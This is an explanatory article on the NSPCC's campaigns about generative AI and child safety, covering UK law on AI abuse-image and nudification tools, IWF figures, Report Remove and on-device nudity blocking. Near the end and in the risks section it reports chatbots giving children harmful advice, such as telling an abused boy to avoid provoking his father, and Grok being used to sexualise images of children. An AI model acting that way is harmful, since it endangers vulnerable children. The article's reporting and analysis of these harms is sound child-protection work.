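# The NSPCC's campaigns on generative AI and child safety

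## The charity and its 2025 research on generative AI

The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC) is a British charity that works to prevent child abuse and support children who have experienced it. Campaigners founded it in London in 1884, and it took its national name in 1889. It runs Childline, a free and confidential counselling service for under-19s. The broadcaster Esther Rantzen set up Childline in 1986, and it joined the NSPCC in 2006. Chris Sherwood became the NSPCC's chief executive in early 2025. In March of that year, he told The Independent that the charity's founders "weren't dealing with generative AI". Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a user's request.

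The NSPCC campaigned from 2018 for a law that would make social media companies answerable for children's safety, with a regulator to enforce it. Parliament passed such a law, the Online Safety Act, in 2023. The charity takes advice on these questions from Voice of Online Youth, a panel of 13- to 17-year-olds from across the UK. In April 2024, fourteen of them began work on a list of five priorities, which became the NSPCC's *Our Manifesto for Change*. One priority is "Regulate AI", and the others concern education, advertising, reporting tools and privacy.

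In January 2024 the charity also partnered with Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families. The two began with a school pilot on digital and AI literacy, according to NSPCC's *New partnership as young people contact Childline about AI related sexual abuse* (2024). The charity said in the same announcement that most of the contacts Childline had received from children about AI concerned sexual images of children, or threats to make such images for blackmail.

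### What the Online Safety Act requires

The Act mainly covers services on which people see content from other users, along with search engines and pornography sites. A company that runs such a service must assess how likely its users are to see illegal content on it, and take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. If children are likely to use a social network or search engine, the company must also assess content that is legal but harmful to them, such as material encouraging self-harm, and protect them from it.

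Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these duties but does not rule on individual posts. It writes codes of practice that set out how companies can comply, investigates companies that seem to fall short, and can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

*The impact of harmful online content on children* (NSPCC, 2026) dates the Act's coming into force to March 2025, when the duties on illegal content took effect. The duties on harmful content followed in July. Ofcom could not yet enforce either set when the NSPCC published its research on generative AI in January 2025, but the charity was already asking for more than the Act provided. It did so because the Act treats AI-generated material on a covered service like any other content but put no general duty on the companies that build generative models. Some chatbots also fell outside the Act altogether,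 and the NSPCC later ran a separate campaign about that gap.

### One research project, two documents

The NSPCC commissioned the research from AWO, a legal and technology consultancy, and drew on it for its own policy paper, *Viewing Generative AI and children's safety in the round* (2025). *Generative AI and Child Safety*, a report by Botton, Harrington and colleagues, gives AWO's findings at greater length and concentrates on what experts thought could be done about the risks. It came out on 12 March 2026, according to Wokingham Borough Council's *Safeguarding Updates*. Readers therefore had to wait more than thirteen months to check the charity's recommendations against the fuller expert material. The report appeared a few weeks before the Crime and Policing Act became law with its new offences on AI abuse-image tools.

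AWO carried out two phases of qualitative interviews and held a workshop with participants from child protection, companies developing generative AI and policymaking. Its task was to identify the risks to children, assess how those risks were developing and collect existing or possible remedies. For its own paper, the NSPCC then consulted 11 members of Voice of Online Youth, aged 13 to 16, and drew on accounts from Childline. It asked the members what they thought of the risks and who should deal with them.

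### The seven risks

The NSPCC named seven risks when it announced the research in *Over three quarters of the UK public want child safety checks* (2025): sexual grooming, sexual harassment, bullying, financially motivated extortion, child sexual abuse material, harmful content, and harmful advertisements and recommendations.

Grooming means winning a child's trust in order to abuse them. Quinn's trade press article, *NSPCC Warns of GenAI's Growing Risk to UK Children*, describes offenders who use AI to pose as children, with altered photographs and synthetic voices. On harassment, the panel's manifesto describes a 15-year-old girl who told Childline that a stranger had made fake nudes of her that appeared to have been taken in her own room. She was afraid her parents would not believe they were fake. Another child reported being bullied by a group of boys at school, who had made a deepfake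 video in which the child appeared to come out as gay.

The extortion case is a tangled one. A boy of 14 had been talking online to a girl who asked him for pictures. He didn't want to show himself, so he sent an AI-made body with a friend's face on it. She put the face on a naked body and threatened to post the result unless he paid her £50. (The NSPCC bases these accounts on real contacts but does not always give the child's exact words.)

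Sexual abuse material is the risk whose volume is most visible. The Independent reported that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that finds such imagery online and has it removed, identified more than 3,000 AI images on a single dark web forum in one month. Harmful content includes false medical advice and chatbot replies that steer children towards self-harm or eating disorders. In a milder case, a 12-year-old girl asked Childline how accurate ChatGPT was, because it had told her she might have anxiety or depression and she had begun to believe it. Members of the youth panel complained about sexual AI imagery in adverts for games and about low-quality AI-made promotions filling their feeds.

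These categories overlap a good deal. The 14-year-old's case is extortion, but it also involves a sexual image of a real child, his friend, who had no part in the conversation. Botton and colleagues also sort the harms by whether a child consumes AI content, makes it, appears in it without consent, or is targeted by someone who uses it. The boy was both a maker and a target in the same exchange. A policy designed only around adult offenders would miss much of his case and all of the school's.

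### From risks to solutions

The NSPCC identifies 27 solutions, which it describes as a mix of technical, educational, legislative and policy changes. It presents them as the solutions available now and a baseline for better ones. The IWF proposes its own measures in *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, and the youth panel proposes others. The table arranges the main proposals from all three by the stage at which each would apply.

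| Stage | Measure | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove child sexual abuse material from the data a model learns from | NSPCC, IWF |
| Model testing | Assess risks before release; allow audits alongside child-safety experts | NSPCC, as Quinn reports |
| Release | Moderate what users make; label AI content; have chatbots refer health questions to trusted services | IWF (moderation), Voice of Online Youth (the rest) |
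| Education | Develop guidance on safe use together with children | NSPCC |
| Law | Make companies accountable for children's safety, with a regulator able to enforce it | NSPCC |

Before training a model, a developer can compare the training data with the Internet Watch Foundation's list of more than three million hashes, which are short codes computed from verified abuse images, and remove any matches. A model trained on the remaining data has less abuse imagery to learn from. But the check catches only images that analysts have already found, and it does not affect models already in circulation.

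The NSPCC wanted developers to test before release whether their products can be made to sexualise a picture of a child, and to hold back any that can. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) objects that permitting companies to run such tests is not the same as requiring them to. After release, moderation could still block a request for such an image or flag the account that made it. These measures depend on the developer wanting to prevent the images. A risk assessment would not stop people who build software specifically to produce fake nudes, so the charity also wanted criminal law.

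Only education would have reached the boy regardless of what software the other person had used. He told Childline that he was ashamed, could not tell his parents and did not know what to do. Knowing where to get help would not have prevented the image, but it might have weakened the threat. A legal duty would act earlier, by making the testing and moderation compulsory for companies under a regulator's jurisdiction.

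Interviews can show that experienced people expect a measure to help, but not how much harm it prevents, so the 27 measures are proposals whose effectiveness is unproven.

### How common are the harms?

The same limit applies to the risks. The NSPCC says AWO set out to identify "evidenced and hypothetical risks", so a harm on the list is not necessarily widespread and may not even have happened yet. Interviews suit that purpose because a specialist may know of a new form of abuse years before it turns up in a survey, but a specialist's own cases don't show how common the abuse is. Some of the press coverage did not make this distinction. Quinn wrote that the research showed offenders "routinely" disguising themselves as children with AI, but expert interviews cannot establish how often this happens. The Childline cases prove that certain harms have happened to real children, but they don't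 give a rate either.

Numbers have to come from other organisations, and they are patchy. Internet Matters, another British online-safety organisation, estimated in October 2024 that four children in every class of thirty (about 13%) had some experience of nude deepfakes, though "some experience" is a loose phrase. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) puts use among adults lower, at two-thirds. The figure for children shows how many a faulty chatbot could reach, but doesn't measure how many have been harmed.

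Children may have different priorities from experts when it comes to the risks of AI. When the children's rights organisation Terre des Hommes asked children about AI, they talked far less about sexual exploitation than the existing literature does, according to its *Launch of Our New Report*. This is weak evidence that the experts have their priorities wrong, since the organisation also noticed that children found some of these subjects hard to raise in a group. Still, the manifesto by the NSPCC's own panel shows a similar pattern. It mentions fake explicit images, but gives at least as much space to chatbots that invent answers, give medical advice or pose as friends. The panel is a useful check on adults' priorities, but its members are eleven teenagers who already advise a child-protection charity, not a representative sample of British children.

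### The four demands and the poll

The NSPCC made four demands based on the research. It called on companies to adopt a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to protect users from foreseeable harm, from the design stage onwards. It called on the government to write that duty into law, so that it does not depend on goodwill. It also wanted children's needs to be central to decisions about the technology, and government, regulators and universities to build up the evidence on generative AI and child safety.

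The charity also made a more contentious request, that the government slow down its AI action plans until a statutory duty of care was in place. Ministers had published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to speed up the building and use of AI in Britain, only two weeks before. LBC (2025) led its report with the charity's request. In Parliament, a member asked what the paper meant for government policy, and the technology minister Feryal Clark replied on 14 February. Clark began by describing existing law, under which services covered by the Online Safety Act had to remove illegal content and keep harmful content from children, whether or not AI had produced it (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This was accurate, but it concerned the services on which content appears, while the NSPCC was asking about the companies whose products generate it.

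To show public backing, the charity published a poll by the research company Savanta, which surveyed 3,356 adults online between 22 and 30 June 2024. Of these, 89% had some level of concern that the technology "may be unsafe for children", and 78% preferred safety checks on new generative AI products, even if this delayed their release, to a quick release without checks.

The sample is large enough that, if it were random, the margin of error on the 78% would be about 1.4 percentage points. Savanta weighted the results only by region and gender, whereas for an IWF poll in March 2026 it also weighted by age and social grade, but better weighting would hardly turn 78% into a minority. The wording matters more. "Some level of concern" covers both mild unease and alarm. The second question offered a choice between checks with a delay and speed without checks, and few people will choose "no safety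 checks" when the only drawback given for checking is a delay. Respondents did not have to weigh a higher price, a useful product that never reached Britain, or a wait of two years rather than two weeks.

So the poll is decent evidence that most adults want these products checked before children use them, but it gives weak support for slowing the government's plans. Neither published question mentioned those plans, which covered much more than consumer products.

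The research likewise supports a duty of care more strongly than it supports holding back a national programme. A duty of care depends on foreseeable harm, and the research lists seven risks from people who work with children and with the technology. Several are backed by actual cases, so a company would find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen them. Parliament does not need to know how common each harm is before requiring a risk assessment, because finding that out is part of the assessment. But holding back a national programme has its own drawbacks, and to weigh them against the harm prevented, ministers would need some idea of how much harm there is and how much of it a delay would avert. The charity had neither figure in January 2025, and its fourth demand was in effect a request for somebody to find them.

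## Making AI abuse-image and nudification tools a crime

AI-generated abuse images of children were already illegal in Britain when ministers proposed the Crime and Policing Act. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photographs and "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, however they were made. A 2009 law covers other images, such as drawings.

Offenders were adapting ordinary AI models to produce abuse imagery and selling them to one another at a good profit, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet on child sexual abuse material (2026). This was not in itself an offence, and if police found such a model on a computer but no images, they could not charge the owner under the image laws. The law on written instructions had a similar gap. Possessing a "paedophile manual" had been a crime since 2015, but the definition left out pseudo-photographs,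 so it did not cover the guides to AI imagery that the IWF found on dark web forums in 2023.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, pressed for an offence covering the models, and the government announced one in February 2025. The NSPCC supported the offence, but Rani Govender, who works on the charity's online safety policy, repeated its broader call for risk assessments before release.

### Do synthetic images have victims?

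In a speech quoted by PoliticsHome, Kidron rejected some people's view that these images are victimless because no child was abused on camera to make them. The victims she listed included children whose pictures offenders use, people forced to watch or copy the imagery, and children whose real abuse goes unnoticed in "a sea of AI-generated material".

The claim plainly fails when an offender alters a photograph of a real child, because other people can recognise the child. Knowing that the pictures were synthetic would have been little comfort to the 15-year-old who told Childline about fake nudes a stranger had made of them. AI can also further harm children who have already been abused. The IWF found a webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. According to the factsheet, offenders also use AI images to groom and blackmail children.

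Images that show no particular child are harder to justify banning, because the argument depends on indirect harm. The government says they normalise abuse, which is plausible, but its factsheet cites no study. The burden on investigators is clearer, since they have to work out whether each realistic image shows a child who needs rescuing, and every synthetic one takes up time. If realistic synthetic images were legal, a defendant could also claim that any photograph was synthetic, leaving prosecutors to prove otherwise.

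### What the IWF has counted

The IWF identified 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it identified in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. Most of the children appeared to be between seven and 13, though IWF (2026) also reported images of children under two.

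The new count of 6,310 covers still images only, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році вже зросла на 40%* (2026) noted in its summary of a Guardian report. It is lower than the 8,029 AI images and videos the IWF assessed in 2025, so it does not support the opening claim in bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) that AI-generated "material" as a whole had passed the 2025 total.

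Video was the big change in 2025. The IWF found 3,440 AI videos of child sexual abuse that year, up from 13 the year before, according to its *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine' adding to 'dangerous' record levels of online abuse* (2026). The increase is alarming, but the percentage the IWF gave, 26,362%, is so high mostly because the starting number was small.

The trend also depends on what the IWF counts. In November 2025 the government announced that reports of AI-generated abuse material had more than doubled, from 199 in January to October 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report is a webpage, which may hold one image or many. The notes to the same press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), show that the number of individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, while the share of them in the most severe legal category rose from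 41% to 56%.

The IWF can count only what its analysts find and assess. PoliticsHome reported that it once found 20,000 AI-generated images on a single forum in one month. Not all were necessarily illegal, but the number is more than three times its total for the first half of 2026, so the count probably depends a good deal on where analysts look. The latest rise is good evidence that illegal AI images are becoming easier to find, but it does not measure how many exist.

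### What the police figures can show

The NSPCC's own figures come from the police, partly through freedom-of-information requests to individual forces. For 2023/24 it reported 38,685 child sexual abuse image offences in England and Wales, or about 106 a day. The total covers all kinds of image and cannot be used to work out how many offences involved AI, because the law puts photographs and pseudo-photographs in the same offence and a force can record a crime correctly without noting whether AI was involved.

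A more recent figure needs even more caution. In *MPs demand action from Big Tech as online child sexual abuse crimes continue to rise* (2026), published on 6 October, the NSPCC estimated that police would have recorded 11,400 offences since 8 June, when the government gave technology companies three months to put nudity-blocking technology on children's phones.

The figure of 11,400 offences is a projection. The charity gives an average of 100 offences a day, which comes to 11,400 over the 114 days from 8 June to 30 September. The daily rate probably comes from earlier records, so the estimate would not reflect any change in offences over the summer. It gives a fair idea of how many crimes police might record during a delay of that length. But a constant daily rate can't support the headline's claim that these crimes "continue to rise", and the figure does not separate offences involving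 AI-generated images from others.

### The offences covering tools and manuals

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April. Section 72, which applies to England and Wales, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating sexual abuse images of children. The next two sections create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A "thing" can be a program, a file or a service, so the offence covers selling online access to a model as well as selling copies of it. The maximum sentence is five years. Making the images is an older offence with a maximum of ten years, though some press coverage gave its maximum as five.

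A person accused of possessing a tool has a defence if they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. An internet company commits no offence by merely carrying the data, or by unknowingly hosting a tool if it removes the tool promptly on finding out. Company directors who consent to their company's offence are also guilty. The police, the intelligence services and Ofcom have defences for their work.

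The offence depends on the tool having been "made or adapted for use" in creating abuse images. Prosecutors do not have to show that anybody produced an image with it, which closes the gap police faced when they found a model but no images. But a general image model that a user misuses was not made for that purpose, and the factsheet says that AI developers are not the target. This limit is reasonable, since few people would want developers imprisoned for their users' crimes, but it means the offence puts no pressure on mainstream companies to make their models harder to misuse.

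Section 75 extends the existing offence covering paedophile manuals in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to include advice on creating abuse images, including AI-generated ones. Scotland gets a new offence covering such manuals.

Neither the tool offence nor the manual offence took effect when the Crime and Policing Act became law. The Act leaves their start dates to regulations, with separate decisions for Scotland and part of the Northern Ireland provisions. The law firm DWF noted in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that only some provisions began on 29 June. The table shows the position for England and Wales in the official text as of 25 August 2026.

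| Measure | What it covers | Maximum sentence | Status on 25 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse-image tools (section 72) | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying them | 5 years | Not in force |
| Manuals (section 75) | Possessing advice on creating abuse images | 3 years | Not in force |
| Nudification tools (section 99) | Making, adapting or supplying them | 3 years | In force since 29 June |
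| Safety testing (sections 111 and 112) | A power to create defences for authorised testers | None | In force since 29 June |

In October a government spokesperson and press reports described the models as banned. That was correct only if ministers had brought the offence into force in the intervening weeks. Either way, the tool offence was not in force between January and June, so the IWF's figures for those months cannot show whether it works.

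### Permission to test

The law on abuse images also meant that a developer risked committing a crime by testing whether its model could produce them. In November 2025 ministers proposed an amendment that would let them authorise AI companies and child-protection bodies, including the IWF, to run such tests. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, welcomed the proposal, saying it could be a "vital step" towards making AI products safe before release.

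The amendment became sections 111 and 112, which allow the Secretary of State to create defences by regulation for authorised testers, attach conditions and charge fees. The defences can also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. A tester has a defence only once ministers have made the regulations and authorised that tester.

The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners thought the proposal too weak. The NSPCC was among them, and Govender argued that developers should have a duty to test. This is a strong objection, because companies that would rather not know about problems with their models don't have to ask for authorisation to test them. Compulsory testing would require more people to handle illegal material, and even for the voluntary scheme the government planned an expert group to prevent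 leaks and look after the researchers. These risks are a reason to run the tests carefully, perhaps through a few specialist bodies, but they don't justify making them optional.

In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the IWF also calls for a ban on nudification tools and a regulatory requirement that AI products be safe by design.

### Nudification tools and the Grok scandal

In December 2025, ministers announced a ban on nudification tools as part of a strategy on violence against women and girls. These tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The NSPCC welcomed the plan but was disappointed that ministers had not also made protections on devices compulsory.

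Within weeks there was a scandal over Grok, the AI chatbot on the social network X, which is not a nudification app. People were using it to make sexualised pictures of women and children and share them on X. The IWF reported criminal imagery of children as young as 11. X responded by limiting image creation to paying subscribers. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that this was "monetising abuse" (Kendall, 2026, *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*).

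Kendall spoke on 12 January, a few hours after Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X's compliance with the Online Safety Act. She said the investigation must not take "months and months". In February Ofcom was still gathering evidence and said the investigation could take months. Ofcom can fine a company and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to block access to its site in Britain.

Sharing intimate deepfakes without consent was already a crime. Parliament had also voted in 2025 to criminalise creating them, but ministers had not yet brought that offence into force. Kendall promised to do so that week. The offence took effect on 6 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act enter into force*.

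Kendall also confirmed that the nudification ban would go into the Crime and Policing Bill, and said it would target tools "designed to create" such images. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, was concerned that a ban on single-purpose apps could miss general-purpose chatbots such as Grok, which had caused the scandal.

The final wording partly meets that concern. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The section does not require this to be the tool's only use. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant was supplying it for that use. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from creating such images without consent.

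The nudification offence might therefore cover a general chatbot with a well-known undressing function and weak safeguards, but probably not one that occasionally produces a fake nude despite serious precautions. Courts will have to decide the cases in between. The defence still gives companies a reason to install safeguards, which the abuse-image tool offence does not.

Section 99 takes its definition of an intimate image from the existing offence of creating deepfakes, which the Act elsewhere labels as concerning adults. Most nudification apps will work on a photograph of an adult, so their suppliers fall under section 99 whatever the age of the people in customers' pictures. But a tool made solely for images of children would come under section 72, which carries the heavier sentence and had not come into force by late August. Section 99 does not cover possession, so a pupil who has a nudification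 app on a phone does not break that section, though using the app to make a sexual image of a classmate would be a crime under the older law.

The Home Office published its police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October, three and a half months after the nudification offence took effect. The guidance is non-statutory and is addressed to chief officers in ordinary police forces and to the heads of the transport, defence and nuclear police.

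### The NSPCC's verdict

Chris Sherwood gave the charity's view of the Act the month after it passed, in *Children must not be collateral damage in the race to AI* (The House, 2026). Sherwood called the ban on abuse-image tools "a vital step forward" and welcomed the change on manuals, but thought the Act as a whole "nowhere near enough" because it deals with AI only once its use becomes criminal.

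That is a fair reading of the law. According to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026), even its provisions on chatbots deal with illegal content. A company can still release a general image model in Britain without first testing whether it will sexualise a picture of a child, and none of the new offences makes failing to test a crime in itself.

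## Removing and blocking images: Report Remove and phone controls

The new offences punish people for making or supplying tools, but they do not remove children's images from the internet. The NSPCC and the IWF run a free service for that, Report Remove, which they launched in June 2021. Anyone under 18 in the UK can use it to report a sexual image of themselves that is online or that they fear somebody will post. More than 4,000 young people have done so, according to the IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*, which covers the service's 2025 results.

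### How a report works

The child first signs in to a Childline account or creates one. They state their age and sex but do not have to say who they are. They then upload the pictures or videos, up to 50 per report, or give the web address where the material appears. Since 2025 they have also been able to say whether they think the material is fake. They get email updates and can talk to a Childline counsellor, online or by phone, through the same account.

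The material goes to the IWF, whose analysts decide whether it is illegal and grade its severity. The child's age matters because a sexual image of a 17-year-old is illegal, while the same image of an 18-year-old usually isn't. If the image is illegal, the IWF computes a hash from it, shares the hash with its member companies and asks any site showing the image to remove it. Companies that check uploads against the IWF's hashes can then block copies. This works even if nobody has posted the image yet, so the service can help a child who is being threatened.

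The NSPCC looks after the child and the IWF deals with the imagery. The two also exchange information. According to the IWF's *Sexually Coerced Extortion*, analysts can alert Childline if a picture suggests blackmail, and Childline can offer tailored support and access to safeguarding services. The charities have also produced materials for schools together, and the IWF works with police so that officers refer children to the service.

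In 2025 Report Remove received 1,894 reports, 66% more than in 2024, and analysts took action on 1,175 of them. The other 719 did not lead to a hash. Some of these may have involved pictures that were humiliating but not illegal, in which case the service can offer the child counselling but cannot get the pictures removed.

### Where hashes stop working

Some kinds of hash still match a known image after it has been resized or slightly edited. But a second fake made from the same school photograph is a new image that needs its own report, and an offender with a nudification tool can keep making more fakes.

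Hashes also work only on services that check the list. New Ofcom rules require more sites to match hashes, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. But children often tell analysts that their pictures are already going round on messaging apps. The blocking covers the open web, according to the IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online 'sextortion'* (2026), and a blackmailer can still reach a victim's contacts through private messages. The IWF therefore overstated the protection in the same announcement when it said Report Remove could "neutralise the threat" from a criminal who threatens to send pictures to those contacts.

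To use Report Remove, a child also has to know that the picture exists. Boys appeared in 79% of the illegal images that children reported through the service in 2025, and most users were aged 14 to 17. The AI imagery that the IWF finds elsewhere mostly shows younger girls. If a stranger alters an eight-year-old's holiday photograph for a dark web forum, the child is unlikely to find out and report it.

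### What children say about faked images

Between January and September 2025, analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 846 reports. In 161 of these (19%), the child said some or all of the imagery had been manipulated, according to the IWF's *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed* (2025). The share for the whole year was also 19% (221 of 1,175).

In the first half of 2026 there were 268 such reports, more than in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The total including reports without confirmed illegal imagery was 420, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

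These figures record what children believe. IWF analysts confirmed that the imagery was illegal, but did not establish by forensic examination that it was fake. "Faked" covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Children generally know whether they posed for a picture, so their answers are decent evidence that somebody faked it, but much weaker evidence of how, because the child usually sees only the result.

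The 420 reports in six months are more than double the 2025 rate, but children are also using the service more for other reasons. Reports rose by 77% around an IWF awareness campaign, according to *Think Before You Share Wins Two Major Sector Awards*. The IWF did not give total reports for the first half of 2026 alongside the new figures, so it is unclear from them whether fakes make up a growing share.

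### The record in sexual extortion

Report Remove received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. In October 2026 the IWF announced that reports in the first six months of the year had already passed the 2025 total, with boys involved in 95% of cases (*'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*). There were 153 reports in the first half of 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *Child sexual extortion cases in the UK soar by 70%*), so the number had more than doubled in a year.

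Greater awareness accounts for some of the rise. Shaun Friel, Childline's director, said in April that the rise left the service with "mixed feelings", because it also meant that more children were willing to ask for help. General publicity would not explain why extortion's share of confirmed reports grew from 23% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, although publicity aimed at blackmailed boys might.

It is unclear how much of this blackmail involves AI. IWF analysts say that offenders can now fake an explicit picture of a child who never sent one, but their analysis of the 2025 reports does not count such cases. In the pattern they describe in most detail, which does not require AI, a stranger poses as someone the boy's own age, proposes swapping nudes, and demands money once the boy has sent one. The reports are good evidence that more boys are reporting blackmail, but they are poor evidence that AI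 is the cause.

### Blocking on the phone

In those cases it is most useful to act before the boy takes the picture, but a removal service cannot do that. The NSPCC therefore wants phones to stop children taking, sending or viewing nude images.

Nudity-blocking technology estimates whether a picture shows a naked body rather than checking for copies of known images, so it can catch an image that no analyst has seen, including one generated a minute ago. Because it runs on the phone, it can stop the camera, or act before an encrypted app scrambles a message. Its drawback is that it relies on an estimate and may flag a medical photograph, whereas a hash match identifies a copy of an image that a person has judged illegal.

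| Situation | Hash matching | Nudity blocking on a child's phone |
|---|---|---|
| A child is about to take a nude picture for a stranger | No help, as the image does not exist yet | Could stop it |
| Someone sends a new fake nude to a child | No help until someone reports it | Could stop the child seeing it |
| A pupil uses a nudification app on their own phone | No help until someone reports it | Could block the result, if the filter covers other companies' apps |
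| An offender alters a clothed photograph on a computer | No help until someone finds or reports it | No help |
| Someone reposts a known image | Blocks it on services that check the list | Stops only children seeing or sending it |

Phone controls may reduce AI harms most in schools, where the person making the fake and the people sharing it are often children with their own phones. They would help least against an adult stranger using a computer. Hiding a blackmailer's fake from the victim would not remove the threat, because the blackmailer would still have the picture and could send a written demand.

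The IWF's main evidence for blocking is that 85% of the reports it acted on in 2025 contained at least one "self-generated" image or video, meaning one made without an abuser physically present, often after grooming or coercion. (The IWF dislikes the term because it seems to blame the child.) *On-device nudity detection has 'powerful role to play'* (2026) also gives the share of individual items, which was much lower, at 25% of images and 45% of videos. The reports come from all over the world, and a British law would reach only some of the phones involved. The measure could still prevent a great deal of abuse, but the 85% figure doesn't show how much.

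### From encouragement to a promised law

In December 2025 ministers said they wanted to make it impossible for children to share nude images on their devices, but they planned only to encourage companies to act. The NSPCC welcomed the ban on nudification tools but was disappointed that these protections would not be mandatory. The IWF also wanted them to be mandatory. In February 2026 the government promised to consult on how companies could stop children sending or receiving nude images.

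The NSPCC continued its campaign with a release that appears in nen.press's *NSPCC calls for mandatory tech to block child sexual abuse images*. The release cited police-recorded image offences and asked companies to install the blocking technology, adding that they should be compelled to do so if they refused. Chris Sherwood said that suitable technology "already exists" and "could be deployed today".

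The government's three-month deadline of 8 June applied to Apple and Google. If they missed it, ministers would legislate, with fines and possibly criminal liability for executives. The two companies could change nearly all British smartphones because they make the operating systems, iOS and Android.

The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told MPs on 8 September that the companies had made "significant commitments" but had not done enough. She mentioned changes to the operating systems and Apple's introduction of age checks. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, cites a Bloomberg report that neither operating system blocked the taking or sending of nudes across the whole device. Nandy promised a law "as soon as we can" but gave no date.

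The government set out three principles for the block the next day, in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026). The block must cover every feature of the device, including the camera and other companies' apps, it must be on by default, and only an adult who has passed a robust age check may switch it off. Ministers are also considering a duty on the apps that children use, and say they will reassess the need for a law if companies solve the problem themselves.

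That offer gave campaigners a reason to keep pressing the companies directly. On 6 October the NSPCC publicised an open letter to Apple and Google from 106 MPs of several parties, including Sarah Champion, Kim Leadbeater and Anneliese Dodds. Blocking is voluntary for now, and the MPs asked the companies to act before the law required it. They also argued that phone controls would protect children on private messaging services, which the planned social media ban for under-16s does not cover.

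In Apple's defence, much of this already exists. AppleInsider's *UK repeats demands for child safety features that Apple already made* (2026) called the company's child-safety tools robust and noted that they were expanding with iOS 27, the latest version of its phone software. Apple has therefore taken some action, but its tools do not meet the government's test, which is that a child should find it impossible to take or see a nude image anywhere on the phone.

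### Privacy and mistakes

Stanciuc reported that privacy experts warn the plan means scanning on the device. Campaigners want the scanning done there because, as the MPs wrote, these crimes happen "out of sight from moderators and regulation", where a filter on the phone can reach them. The filter can block a picture without sending it to Apple, the police or a parent. The privacy objection would be far stronger if the law required phones to report what they found, but none of the three published principles requires this.

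It is harder to rule out that the filter will be extended to other content. Once every phone has a filter that examines pictures in every app, a later government could ask for it to look for something else, and most of the engineering would already be done. The government's reply, in effect, is that its plan is narrow and concerns only nude images and children. But principles in a press release do not bind a future minister, so the Act itself would have to limit what the filter may look for and forbid reporting.

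Age checks would affect adults most, because anyone who wanted an unrestricted phone would have to prove their age, perhaps with an identity document or a face scan. A check strict enough to stop a determined 16-year-old would probably require more personal data than a lax one. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, defends the arrangement by arguing that companies should have to establish that a user is an adult, and that children should not have to protect themselves. That is a good argument for having the block on by default, but it leaves open what data companies may collect and how long they may keep it.

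Phone filters can also block harmless pictures by mistake. If a filter wrongly blocked one harmless picture in a thousand, a phone that handles fifty pictures a day would have a wrong block about every three weeks. Under the government's principles, a 17-year-old could not override it, even to send a doctor a photograph of a rash. Even if the technology exists, as Sherwood says, it could still make too many errors. The IWF takes a more careful position, asking companies to introduce the controls in consultation with child development experts and to combine them with protections on platforms. Ministers have not said what error rate they would accept.

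The planned law could conflict with the NSPCC's work on Report Remove. A child who uploads a picture to the service is sending a nude image from a phone, which the law would make impossible. Unless Parliament makes an exception, the block could prevent children from using Report Remove to take down images that were shared despite it.

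## Chatbots, Childline's evidence and the case for a duty of care

Children also contact Childline about what chatbots have told them. *Children Are Turning To AI Chatbots For Mental Health Support* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI came up in 367 counselling sessions between April and September 2025, more than four times as many as in the same months of 2024. Of these, 191 concerned wellbeing, which covers mental health, self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

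In January 2024, when most contacts about AI concerned sexual images or blackmail, the NSPCC noted only a few mentions of ChatGPT, usually from children who wanted information or reassurance about something they had seen online. The charity gave no total because the numbers were low and it wanted to protect the children's confidentiality, so its figures don't show whether contacts about images have fallen. Given the rise in faked images at Report Remove, conversations about chatbots have probably added to contacts about images rather than replaced them.

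A 16-year-old boy told Childline that his father shouted at him and kicked him, and that he was scared when his father was due to collect him from school. He had asked an AI chatbot for advice, and it told him not to provoke his father or react, because his father would stay calm if he did. The boy doubted this, as he thought his father sometimes did it simply because they were alone and nobody would find out.

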